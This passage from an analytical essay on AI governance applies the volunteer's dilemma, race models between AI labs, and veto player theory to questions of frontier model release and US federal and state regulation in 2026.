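So far, acting has had no downside for the actor. But sometimes the useful act is to raise an alarm, and the actor who raises it suffers a loss that the others avoid. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game with this structure, in which everyone in a group benefits if at least one member volunteers, but only volunteers suffer the loss. Each player would rather someone else volunteered, but would rather volunteer than have nobody do it.

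Let b be each player's benefit and c the cost of volunteering, with c smaller than b. In the symmetric equilibrium each player is indifferent between volunteering, which yields b − c for certain, and waiting, which yields b if anybody else volunteers. The chance that all n − 1 others hold back must then be c/b, and the chance that nobody at all volunteers is

(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If the cost c of raising the alarm is a fifth of the benefit b, a lone actor always raises it. With two actors, each does so 80% of the time, and nobody does 4% of the time. With ten, each does so only 16% of the time, and nobody does 17% of the time, a chance that approaches 20% as the group grows. Being able to leave the job to someone else doesn't make the actors better off, since each still gains b − c on average, the same as if it had raised the alarm itself.

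*Let George Do It* relates the game to the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that larger groups fall further short of supplying what their members need in common. Diekmann also connects the game with "diffusion of responsibility", the tendency of bystanders to leave an emergency to each other, which the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968. Experiments support the prediction that individuals volunteer less in larger groups. They give weaker support to the prediction that larger groups fail more often as a whole.

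A frontier developer could face this choice if it discovered that a safety test used across the industry misses a dangerous ability. Publishing the discovery might delay its own next model and attract regulators' attention, while its competitors would benefit from the warning without taking those risks. If several developers have probably noticed the same flaw, each has a reason to wait for another to report it. The incentive to release a model is usually the opposite, because the developer that releases it collects the revenue. Adding developers therefore increases the number that might release a dangerous model and makes each one less likely to warn about it.

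Being the first to stop is harder than being the first to warn, because one developer's pause does little if the others continue. A single public warning can inform everyone, but several developers may have to stop before anyone benefits. Peña (2024) reports that the result extends to goods that need more than one volunteer, so both the share of people who volunteer and the chance of success fall as the group grows.

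This depends on the burden of volunteering staying the same however many people volunteer. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) instead assumes that each extra volunteer greatly reduces the burden on all of them. If the initial burden is low enough, a larger group can then be more likely to succeed, even though each member is less willing to act. Joint disclosure might work like this for AI developers, because a company that reports a problem alongside four competitors is less exposed than one that reports it alone. A legal duty to report would go further, because companies could then be penalized for keeping quiet.

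### Whether people reason this way

Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could usually manage this kind of reasoning. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested it in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They gave volunteers private clues about which of two states, representing guilt and innocence, was true, and had them vote in groups of three or six. Some groups needed a majority to convict, and others needed a unanimous vote. Some could deliberate first.

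When conviction required a unanimous vote, many people voted to convict even though their own clue pointed to innocence. Without deliberation, they did so somewhat more than a third of the time in groups of three and a little under half the time in groups of six, compared with theoretical predictions of 31% and 65%. People adjusted in the right direction, but they responded to group size much less than the theory predicts.

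The theory did worse at predicting what whole groups would decide. Groups that needed a unanimous vote to convict convicted innocent defendants less often than groups that needed only a majority, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model implies. Under the unanimity rule, one person who voted to acquit instead of following the strategic logic could prevent a conviction. This protected innocent defendants, but where one actor can release a model alone, the same unpredictability makes harmful releases more likely than they would be in equilibrium.

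Companies with money at stake seem to do better. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) examines US government auctions of oil and gas leases on 1,260 tracts off Texas and Louisiana between 1954 and 1970. Companies could run seismic surveys of a tract before bidding but could not drill. They were about equally well informed, yet they often interpreted the surveys very differently. Production records up to 1991 show roughly what each tract was worth.

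Hendricks and colleagues measured the winner's curse by comparing all the tracts on which companies bid a given amount with those they won at that price. The tracts they won were worth less, by an average of $2.73 million (in 1982 dollars) where six or fewer large bidders were potential competitors and $6.13 million where there were seven or more. Winning was therefore a worse sign when there were many rivals, just as being the only developer willing to release a model is a worse sign when there are many other developers.

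The companies mostly allowed for this. On the more competitive tracts, they bid only about a third of what a tract was worth on average when they won it. Their average profits were essentially the same on both sets of tracts, whereas bidders who ignored the winner's curse should have earned much less where competition was stronger. The data were also inconsistent with a model in which each company judged its chances of winning correctly but ignored that winning was bad news about a tract's value. But on the less competitive tracts, the companies tended to overestimate the tracts' value, especially when they bid more than about $1 million.

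We can't assume AI developers would do the same, because they get little comparable practice with catastrophic risks. The large oil companies bid on hundreds of tracts, and a company that overpaid found out when it drilled and could correct its next bid.

When one actor can decide the outcome, it is also not enough for actors to behave well on average. Hendricks and colleagues tested the large oil companies separately for rational bidding, and most passed, but Texaco did not. It ignored the winner's curse, and its bids exceeded the average value of its tracts even before adjusting for the curse. A company that overbids in an auction mainly hurts itself. In the worked example with fifteen developers, however, the chance of a harmful release rises from 43% to 55% if one developer simply follows its own test while the others keep to the equilibrium, and to 73% if three do.

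## Does each developer take more risk when it has more rivals?

Under the any-one rule, three developers who each have a 10% chance of releasing a harmful model run a combined risk of 27%. If competition raised each developer's chance to 20%, the combined risk would be 49%. In most models of racing, each developer's chance rises with the number of rivals.

Developers in a race can cut corners on safety even when they agree exactly on how dangerous a technology is, because each wants to be first. In most race models, finishing first and deploying the system are a single step.

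### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) introduced the model that much of this work builds on. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

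A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Skill counts for more when µ is larger. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. This outweighs any difference in skill when µ is below 1 but seldom changes the winner when µ is 10.

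The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose they all choose the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, so the expected gain is εes/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

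s = µ / (en)

or teams take complete precautions if this comes out above 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en).

The number of rivals affects this calculation only by changing how much a team has to lose. A small cut in safety improves a team's chances by the same amount whether it has one rival or twenty, but a team with twenty rivals is unlikely to win, so it has less to lose from building something unsafe. A team with no rivals wins whatever it does, so it takes every precaution. The table gives the chance of disaster at the highest enmity, e = 1.

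| Number of teams | Corner-cutting decides most races (µ = 0.2) | Both matter (µ = 1) | Skill matters more (µ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 93% | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 96% | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 98% | 90% | 80% |

Extra teams change the risk little when µ is very low or very high. When µ is near zero, corner-cutting almost entirely determines which team wins, and two teams are enough to make disaster very likely. When µ is 10 or more, even ten teams take complete precautions. Between these extremes, extra teams raise the risk substantially, and the first few raise it most. At µ = 1, the third team adds 17 percentage points to the risk and the tenth adds about one.

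Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in this model, so adding a team doesn't add another chance of an accident. The whole increase in risk comes from each team lowering its safety. The any-one formula instead holds each actor's care fixed and counts the chances of an accident. A real industry could have both effects at once.

The number of teams and their enmity appear only as the product en, so halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) build on this version of rivalry in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They show that if developers pledge part of any enormous future profits to good causes, the gap between winning and losing shrinks, which gives them less reason to skimp on safety.

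More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weaker teams take the greatest risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. This effect dominates when capability matters a lot. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. At µ = 1, however, it rises from 56% to 72%.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability and, at high enmity, most likely when they all know everyone's. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to the model of the race and found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead almost settles who wins. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because rivals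 who discover that they are far apart compete less, and this lowers the risk by more than discovering that they are close raises it.

### The same resources, split among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety, whereas teams in the 2013 model have no budget. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to end in catastrophe.

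When the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed. That change in spending alone makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more likely to be catastrophic. This situation is more like breaking up a large company than adding a new competitor with its own money and chips.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which a firm expects to lose from building AGI but races anyway. With fewer firms, it expects to gain. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

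A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, building AGI is worth 20 to the winner on average. If more competition raises that chance to 60%, building AGI is worth −20, and every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds it gets −60 on average, so each firm keeps racing unless it can also stop the others.

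This might explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions to develop it. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. Fudenberg and Koh quote these remarks at the start of a paper on two firms pacing each other. The remarks are weak evidence for the model, though, because an executive who doesn't expect competitors to slow down loses nothing by endorsing the idea.

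The effect of limiting computing power depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the danger when there are very few firms and reduce it when there are many.

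Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several other measures can help in some circumstances. Consolidation reverses the effect of splitting the industry up. A firm that convincingly commits to going slower gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A public project that puts safety ahead of speed can also make private competitors more cautious. So, contrary to the general pattern, adding a developer can lower the risk if its aims differ from the others'.

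### What a month's delay costs a racing lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of the race during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

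A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stood to gain. Going slower affects the risk of a catastrophe in two opposite ways. It gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs the period in which labs run dangerous systems. In the baseline, the first effect is larger, so delay makes a catastrophe less likely.

Whether a lab accepts one more month of delay depends on these quantities:

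- N is the number of labs.
- V is the value of a month: the fall in the industry's total hazard if every lab takes a month longer. (A total hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H).)
- r is the monthly discount rate, the proportion by which a payoff loses value when it comes a month later.
- Π is the prize for commercial leadership, which one lab wins, and B is what each lab is worth without it. The prize's share of the whole industry's value is π = Π/(Π + NB).
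- κ measures how much the prize depends on speed. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ).

Suppose all the labs are level, and one of them considers arriving a month later. It accounts for one Nth of the hazard, so the industry's hazard falls by V/N, which raises the lab's expected payoff by the same proportion. Against this, the lab loses r because its payoff comes later. It also loses ground in the contest. Its chance of the prize was 1/N and falls by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplied by the prize Π and divided by the lab's expected stake, Π/N + B, this is a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

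V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If a common rule delays all the labs together, the industry's hazard falls by V and no lab's odds change. The labs would then accept the delay whenever V ≥ r.

Both parts of a racing lab's hurdle rise with the number of labs. The first, Nr, rises because a lab counts only the danger to itself from its own research, which is a smaller share of the total danger when there are more labs. The second, (N − 1)π, rises because the lab has more rivals who could take the prize, even though π itself falls as labs are added.

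The baseline has three labs, with r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The hurdle is then 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Gan varies the number of labs while keeping the prize at three times B, with the following results.

| Who sets the pace | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
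|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five labs racing | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The risk stops rising once there are four labs only because they already spend everything outside the fixed safety budget on capability and can't shift any more to it.

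Gan does not present these illustrative inputs as estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and κ is set so that three labs spend exactly half of their computing power on capability. The figure for three labs is therefore an assumption, and the model calculates only how the risk changes from there. That change is also sensitive to κ. If speed mattered half as much for winning the prize, three racing labs would face a 49% chance of catastrophe, less than two labs do in the baseline. The value of a head start may therefore matter at least as much as the number of labs.

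Reaching 6% also requires labs to spend almost nothing on capability for nearly six years. If the common rule is allowed to delay the end of takeoff by at most twelve months, the lowest risk it can achieve is 47%. And if racing at full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller reduction in percentage points.

Gan also separates the two forces behind the race. If a lottery awarded the prize regardless of speed, three labs would slow down enough to bring the risk to 12%, even though each still ignored most of the danger its research posed to the others. If speed still helped a lab win but each lab fully counted the danger from its own research, the risk would be 33%. The two forces amplify each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to its gains from speed.

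### When each lab slows but the total still rises

The results so far are based on the assumption that a fixed total danger is divided among the labs, so at a given level of research, five labs together are exactly as dangerous as two. This isolates how labs' behaviour changes with their number, but a new lab with its own advanced AI probably adds some danger.

Gan therefore tries a second version in which each lab's hazard is fixed at a third of the baseline total. The hurdle becomes 3r + 3κ(N − 1)π/N, which is 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Adding a lab no longer shrinks the share of the danger that the others count, and beyond three labs the prize becomes too small a part of what each lab can expect. The fourth and fifth labs therefore make every lab slightly more cautious.

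Total risk still rises with each added lab in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five. The paper's other results imply that each of five labs would spend 25% to 50% of its computing power on capability, and that the chance of catastrophe would be between 83% and 90%. A regulator who saw every developer becoming more careful as the industry grew could wrongly conclude that the industry was becoming safer.

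### One lab that holds back

If one of three racing labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research, but only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three. A milder pledge by one lab achieves a similar share of the reduction possible if all three make it. If one lab goes down to 10%, the risk is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

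In Gan's model, whether rivals follow one lab's small slowdown depends on how many labs there are. They slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs that threshold is zero, so the rival always follows. With three labs it is 3, which is also the baseline value of Π/B. With four it is 8, so at the baseline value a small slowdown by one lab would strengthen the others' incentive to speed up. When each lab has only a small chance of winning, a competitor's slowdown makes it more worthwhile for the others to compete. The hopeful result about commitment from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues may therefore apply best to an industry with very few firms.

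Requiring more safety work also reduces risk less than it might seem to, because labs respond by doing more capability research. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set the pace. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that lets each company choose its own speed.

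### If labs published everything

The race would also disappear if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All labs would then work from the same frontier, so none could win the prize by moving faster. Each lab's research would change the arrival date and the danger for all labs in the same proportion. A lab deciding whether to speed up would weigh the industry's full hazard against its own discounting, and its condition for accepting a delay would be V ≥ r, the same as under a common rule.

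Gan calls this open source in its ideal form and lists several ways real publication falls short of it. If a lab publishes late, it keeps a head start until then. If it keeps some research private, it again has a reason to speed up. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

That omission is serious for anyone worried about how many actors can release a dangerous model. Publication removes the labs' motive to race each other, but it also worsens the unilateralist's curse by giving more people the knowledge needed to build such a model. Although the result is a good argument that secrecy drives racing among a closed group of labs, it gives little reason to publish dangerous findings to the world.

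### Waiting to see what happens to a rival

In the models above, a rival is only someone to beat. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm may also learn from its rival's release. Two firms can each release a new AI technology now, or test it internally and decide later. Releasing a technology now reveals whether it is safe. If the two firms' technologies are similar, the firm that waited also learns a good deal about the safety of its own.

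Waiting has a downside because the first firm to release gets a lasting advantage. Its users' data help it improve the model, its AI speeds up work on the next version, and customers find it hard to switch. The paper represents this advantage as the share of the later market that an early entrant keeps if the other firm also enters.

An example using the paper's formulas shows how the balance can change. Suppose the two firms' technologies are so similar that both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 60% chance that they are unsafe. A firm earns 1 in each period that it supplies the whole market with a safe product, and loses 1 if it supplies the whole market with an unsafe one. If both firms enter at the start, they share profits and losses equally. The table gives one firm's expected profit over both periods. In the first case, an early entrant keeps 60% of the market and internal tests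 catch 75% of unsafe products. In the second, it keeps 90% and tests catch 95%.

| What the firms do now | Small advantage, weaker tests | Large advantage, better tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| This firm releases, its rival waits | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| This firm waits, its rival releases | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Both wait | 0.07 | 0.17 |

With a small advantage, each firm does better by waiting whatever its rival does, so neither releases. Each hopes to learn from the other's release, but both would earn more if they both released.

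When the advantage is large, each firm does best by copying its rival. If both wait, they earn 0.17 each, and neither has a reason to change. But if each expects the other to release, both release and earn 0.10 each. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to "fear of missing out". A slightly safer technology can leave both firms worse off. If the chance that it is unsafe were 55% instead of 60%, each firm would release at once whatever it expected its rival to do, and both would earn less than if both had waited.

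More similar technologies can lead firms either to race or to wait. Similarity makes a rival's experience more informative, which favours waiting. But it also makes it more likely that both products will turn out to be safe and compete later, which makes an early lead more valuable. In the paper's general analysis, similarity makes a premature race more likely when the advantage of going first is large, and mostly makes firms more likely to hold back when that advantage is smaller.

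Choi and colleagues call the second problem "insufficient entry", but in the example entry is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' joint profit. The public bears harm that the firms don't pay for, and if that harm is large, society usually does best when neither firm releases early. Making firms liable for more of the damage would bring their joint interest closer to the public's. Liability alone would not stop them from racing, because each could still gain at the other's expense by releasing first.

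The paper has only two firms, so it leaves open how a third would change their behavior. A third firm would give the others one more release to learn from, and also one more competitor that could take the early lead. More importantly, the paper assumes that a firm can end the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. That is reasonable for an AI model that gives bad medical advice from the company's own servers. The assumption fails for published weights and for a catastrophe like the one in Gan's model, which would leave no rival able to use what it had learned.

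## When does an extra veto block a release, and when does it block a rule?

A regulator could stop developers from racing, but it needs the legal power, which several political bodies usually have to agree to grant. Requiring developers to get approval from one more body makes a risky deployment less likely. But if the extra body can veto safety laws, it can make a risky deployment more likely, because it may stop those laws from passing.

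### How vetoes limit change

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) presents the political scientist George Tsebelis's general theory of how veto players affect policy. A veto player is an individual or group that must agree before a policy can change. The US Constitution creates three: the House, the Senate and the president. In a coalition government, each party usually counts as one, because a partner that objects strongly enough can resign and bring the government down. A chamber that can only delay laws, like the British House of Lords, does not count.

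Each veto player has an ideal policy and agrees to a change only if the new policy is closer to that ideal than the current one. The win set is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the current one. A small win set allows only minor changes, and an empty one leaves the current policy in place.

Suppose a scale of strictness runs from 0, where developers may release anything, to 10, where they may release almost nothing. The current rule is 2, and three bodies, whose ideal rules are 4, 6 and 8, must all agree to change it. Each body accepts only rules that are closer to its ideal than the current rule is. The body at 4 therefore accepts rules between 2 and 6, the body at 6 accepts rules between 2 and 10, and the body at 8 accepts any rule above 2. Only rules between 2 and 6 are acceptable to all three, so the body at 4 alone sets the upper limit. In general, if every body wants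 a stricter rule than the current one, q, and the least strict body's ideal is m, the rules they all accept, called the win set, run from q to 2m − q.

The table shows what happens if a fourth body gets a veto.

| Ideal of the fourth body | Rules it prefers to the current one | Rules that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| No fourth body | | 2 to 6 |
| 5 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 6 |
| 2.5 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | None |

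A body at 5 changes nothing, because it prefers any rule that the bodies on either side of it both prefer. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed" and shows that this holds wherever the current policy lies. A body at 2.5 wants only a slightly stricter rule, so it rejects anything above 3. A body at 1 wants a looser rule, so no change can satisfy both it and the others.

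Vetoes protect strict rules in the same way. If the current rule is anywhere between 4 and 8, the original three bodies cannot agree to move it, because at least one wants it looser and at least one stricter. Giving a veto to a body at 1 would widen this range to 1 through 8. An extra veto player therefore makes policy more stable only if its ideal lies outside the range of the existing players' ideals. This is why Tsebelis considers the distance between veto players as well as their number.

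Stability also depends on how united each veto player is, because a united party blocks more than a divided one. Suppose a party votes on packages that set both how much testing to require and how heavily to fine companies that skip it. Different majorities within the party may accept different packages, so the party can accept some that a single person at the centre of its views would refuse. Tsebelis measures internal disagreement by the radius r of a central region called the yolk. If the current policy is a distance d from the centre of the yolk, a single person at that centre accepts only policies within d of it. A party that votes by majority may accept some that are further away, up to d + 2r. On a single scale like the one above, this effect disappears, and a group votes like its middle member.

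The win set gives only the limits of what can pass. An agenda setter, in Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002), is a veto player that makes the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the body at 4 makes the offer, it proposes 4 and the other two accept. If the body at 8 makes it, it proposes a rule just under 6. With a fourth veto player at 2.5, the result can't exceed 3 whoever makes the offer, so control of the agenda matters less when vetoes have shrunk the win set.

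A formal list of veto players can also understate the obstacles to changing a rule. In the US Senate, opponents can keep debating a bill indefinitely (a filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end the debate. Suppose the senators' preferred rules are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the current rule is 2. A simple majority would accept any rule from 2 up to 8, but 60 senators would accept only rules up to 6.

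### How well the theory fits real legislatures

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested the theory on laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Governments with more parties and greater ideological distance between them produced fewer significant laws. Governments that lasted longer, or that differed more from their predecessors, produced more. The last result is what we would expect from the win set, because parties that all dislike the rules they inherit have more room to change them.

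Tsebelis reported in 2000 that the link between veto players and laws was significantly stronger in coalitions that had no more parties than they needed for a majority. This supports the proposed mechanism, since a surplus party can vote against a law without stopping it. Tsebelis also describes how the European Community removed some vetoes in 1987 by introducing qualified majority voting in the Council of Ministers, which had in practice needed unanimity. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The example probably overstates the effect of the voting rule, because governments that wanted a single market had reason to change the rule.

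The United States fits the theory less well. The political scientist David Mayhew found in 1991 that the country passed about as many important laws when the parties split control of the presidency and Congress as when one party held both. Tsebelis replies that the filibuster gives the minority party a veto in either case, so an election that gives one party control of both removes fewer obstacles than it seems to.

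That reply is plausible, but it required re-examining who really had a veto after the numbers failed to fit. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, Ganghof (2003) reviews the empirical studies and finds that researchers have trouble identifying the relevant veto players, showing that different kinds are equivalent, and specifying what each one wants.

Anyone who already knows an outcome can often find a count of veto players that fits it. Tsebelis's two counts for Bill Clinton's presidency illustrate this. In 1995 he proposed counting the House, the Senate and the president as a single veto player after the 1992 election, because they agreed on at least some issues. He wrote that early results showed an end to deadlock. In 2000 he counted them as three players with close but not identical positions, which helped to explain why Clinton's ambitious healthcare plan had failed.

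Another weakness is that comparative studies often use crude measures and data, as Jahn (2011) complains in *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics*. Researchers also disagree about who controls proposals. Becher (2009), in *Constraining Ministerial Power*, assumes that each cabinet minister controls the agenda in their own field, so that the other veto players limit how far a minister can move policy towards their party's goals.

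For AI, the preferences are probably the hardest part to determine. Within months, the Trump administration went from promising never to require approval for AI models to clearing individual releases, as the Center for American Progress points out. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of an extra veto's effect than exactly which rule will pass.

### Why the default decides what a veto protects

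Tsebelis usually writes "status quo", but he notes in both the 1995 article and the 2002 book that "default" would be more accurate. A veto preserves whatever happens if nobody agrees on anything new, whether that outcome is good or bad. In the book's example, several veto players will preserve high budget deficits in a country used to them, such as Italy, and low deficits in a country used to those, such as Switzerland.

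The same is true of rules for AI. Bodies with ideals at 1, 4, 6 and 8 would preserve a rule of 2, under which developers release models freely, and also a rule of 7, under which developers need approval first. More vetoes in the legislature therefore protect risky deployment if release is the default, but protect the approval requirement if the law already has one.

A veto can also overturn a decision to block a release. The Center for American Progress wants any order restricting a model to face judicial review and possibly an override by Congress. These safeguards would make it harder for a president to punish a disfavoured company, but they would also let a court or Congress lift a block, so more releases would go ahead, including some risky ones.

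A default can get worse even if nobody changes the law, because a rule that requires little of developers may be adequate while models are weak but much too lax once they can help with serious attacks. Suppose stronger models reduce the effective strictness of the current rule from 2 to 1. A body whose ideal strictness is 2.5 would then accept rules as strict as 4, when before it would have accepted nothing above 3. Reluctant legislators may therefore agree to stricter rules as the danger grows, though a harmful model may already have been released by then.

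Legislatures can delegate decisions to avoid repeating the whole legislative process for each one. Tsebelis observes that political systems with many veto players let independent central banks set interest rates, because negotiations between several bodies would take too long. Similarly, every veto player would have to approve a law creating an AI regulator once, and the regulator could then handle individual models by itself.

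### One administration, acting without Congress

The voluntary framework of June 2026 is based on *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of systems' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". The order does not allow the government to stop a release or fine a developer that refuses to take part.

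Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop two models anyway. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, one of the models. Transformer reported that Amazon had apparently prompted the order by reporting a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Transformer also objected that the decision was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

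OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 involved even less formal power, since the company complied with a request. For the twelve days before the administration reportedly cleared a wider launch, the default for the general public was effectively no release, although no statute had changed.

These events match another of Tsebelis's predictions, that officials and judges may make policy themselves when many vetoes prevent legislators from acting. The administration relied on an existing law for the power to block releases instead of waiting for a new one. But the export controls are only one case, and an administration might have preferred to act alone even if Congress had been able to agree.

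Policy is also less stable when an administration acts alone. It can impose a restriction and lift it within three weeks, and its successor could abandon the practice without asking Congress. Developers can't easily tell what they must do to avoid being stopped, because the government has not published the voluntary framework that it reportedly completed in early August. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that the trigger for a review should be only a first screen, used alongside tests for dangerous capabilities and checks on whether the developer plans to publish the weights. A threshold based only on computing power would miss changes made after training with little computing power.

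Courts could weaken the government's power to block releases. Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system would need authority from an existing or new statute, and that judges would quickly stop it otherwise. Tsebelis treats a court as equivalent to another legislative chamber when a law needs the court's agreement. After the French left won power in 1981, opponents challenged most of its important decisions before the Constitutional Council. Parliamentary majorities began copying the council's earlier wording into new laws to avoid being overruled. A US regulator would probably also write its rules to avoid being overruled by judges.

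### What Congress could change

Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in strictness and in the default they set.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would keep release as the default. By contrast, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release.

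The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time given that developers replace their models several times a year.

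To become law, each proposal must pass the House, win enough senators to overcome a filibuster, and get either the president's signature or the votes of two thirds of both chambers. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer. As in the earlier example, a proposal's chances depend on the least willing body whose agreement it needs, so more support from people who already favour strict rules will not help. For the same reason, a weaker bill is more likely to pass, though it may also allow more risky deployments.

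If the MONITOR Act passed, the same obstacles would protect it. A later majority in Congress that wanted to restore free release would need to overcome a filibuster and get the president's agreement. Supporters of fast deployment therefore have good reason to fight an approval requirement before it becomes law, and its advocates to seek a statute rather than an executive order.

### The states and attempts to override them

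Three large states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

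These laws rely on disclosure, audits and penalties, and none of them requires a developer to get a state's approval before releasing a model. But a company may hold back a model if it has to publish an alarming risk assessment, and an incident report may alert a body that can intervene.

California shows how one reluctant veto player can narrow a law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which put it outside the win set, but a year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

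A state can pass a disclosure law without any other state's consent, so the country operates under something like an any-one rule for disclosure. A developer that publishes its safety framework to comply with California's law has published it for everybody, so the most demanding state can effectively set the national minimum. Having more states with the power to legislate therefore makes strict disclosure rules more likely and, by the logic of the unilateralist's curse, also makes badly designed ones more likely.

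Opponents of these laws have tried to get the federal government to override them, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but this one told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court.

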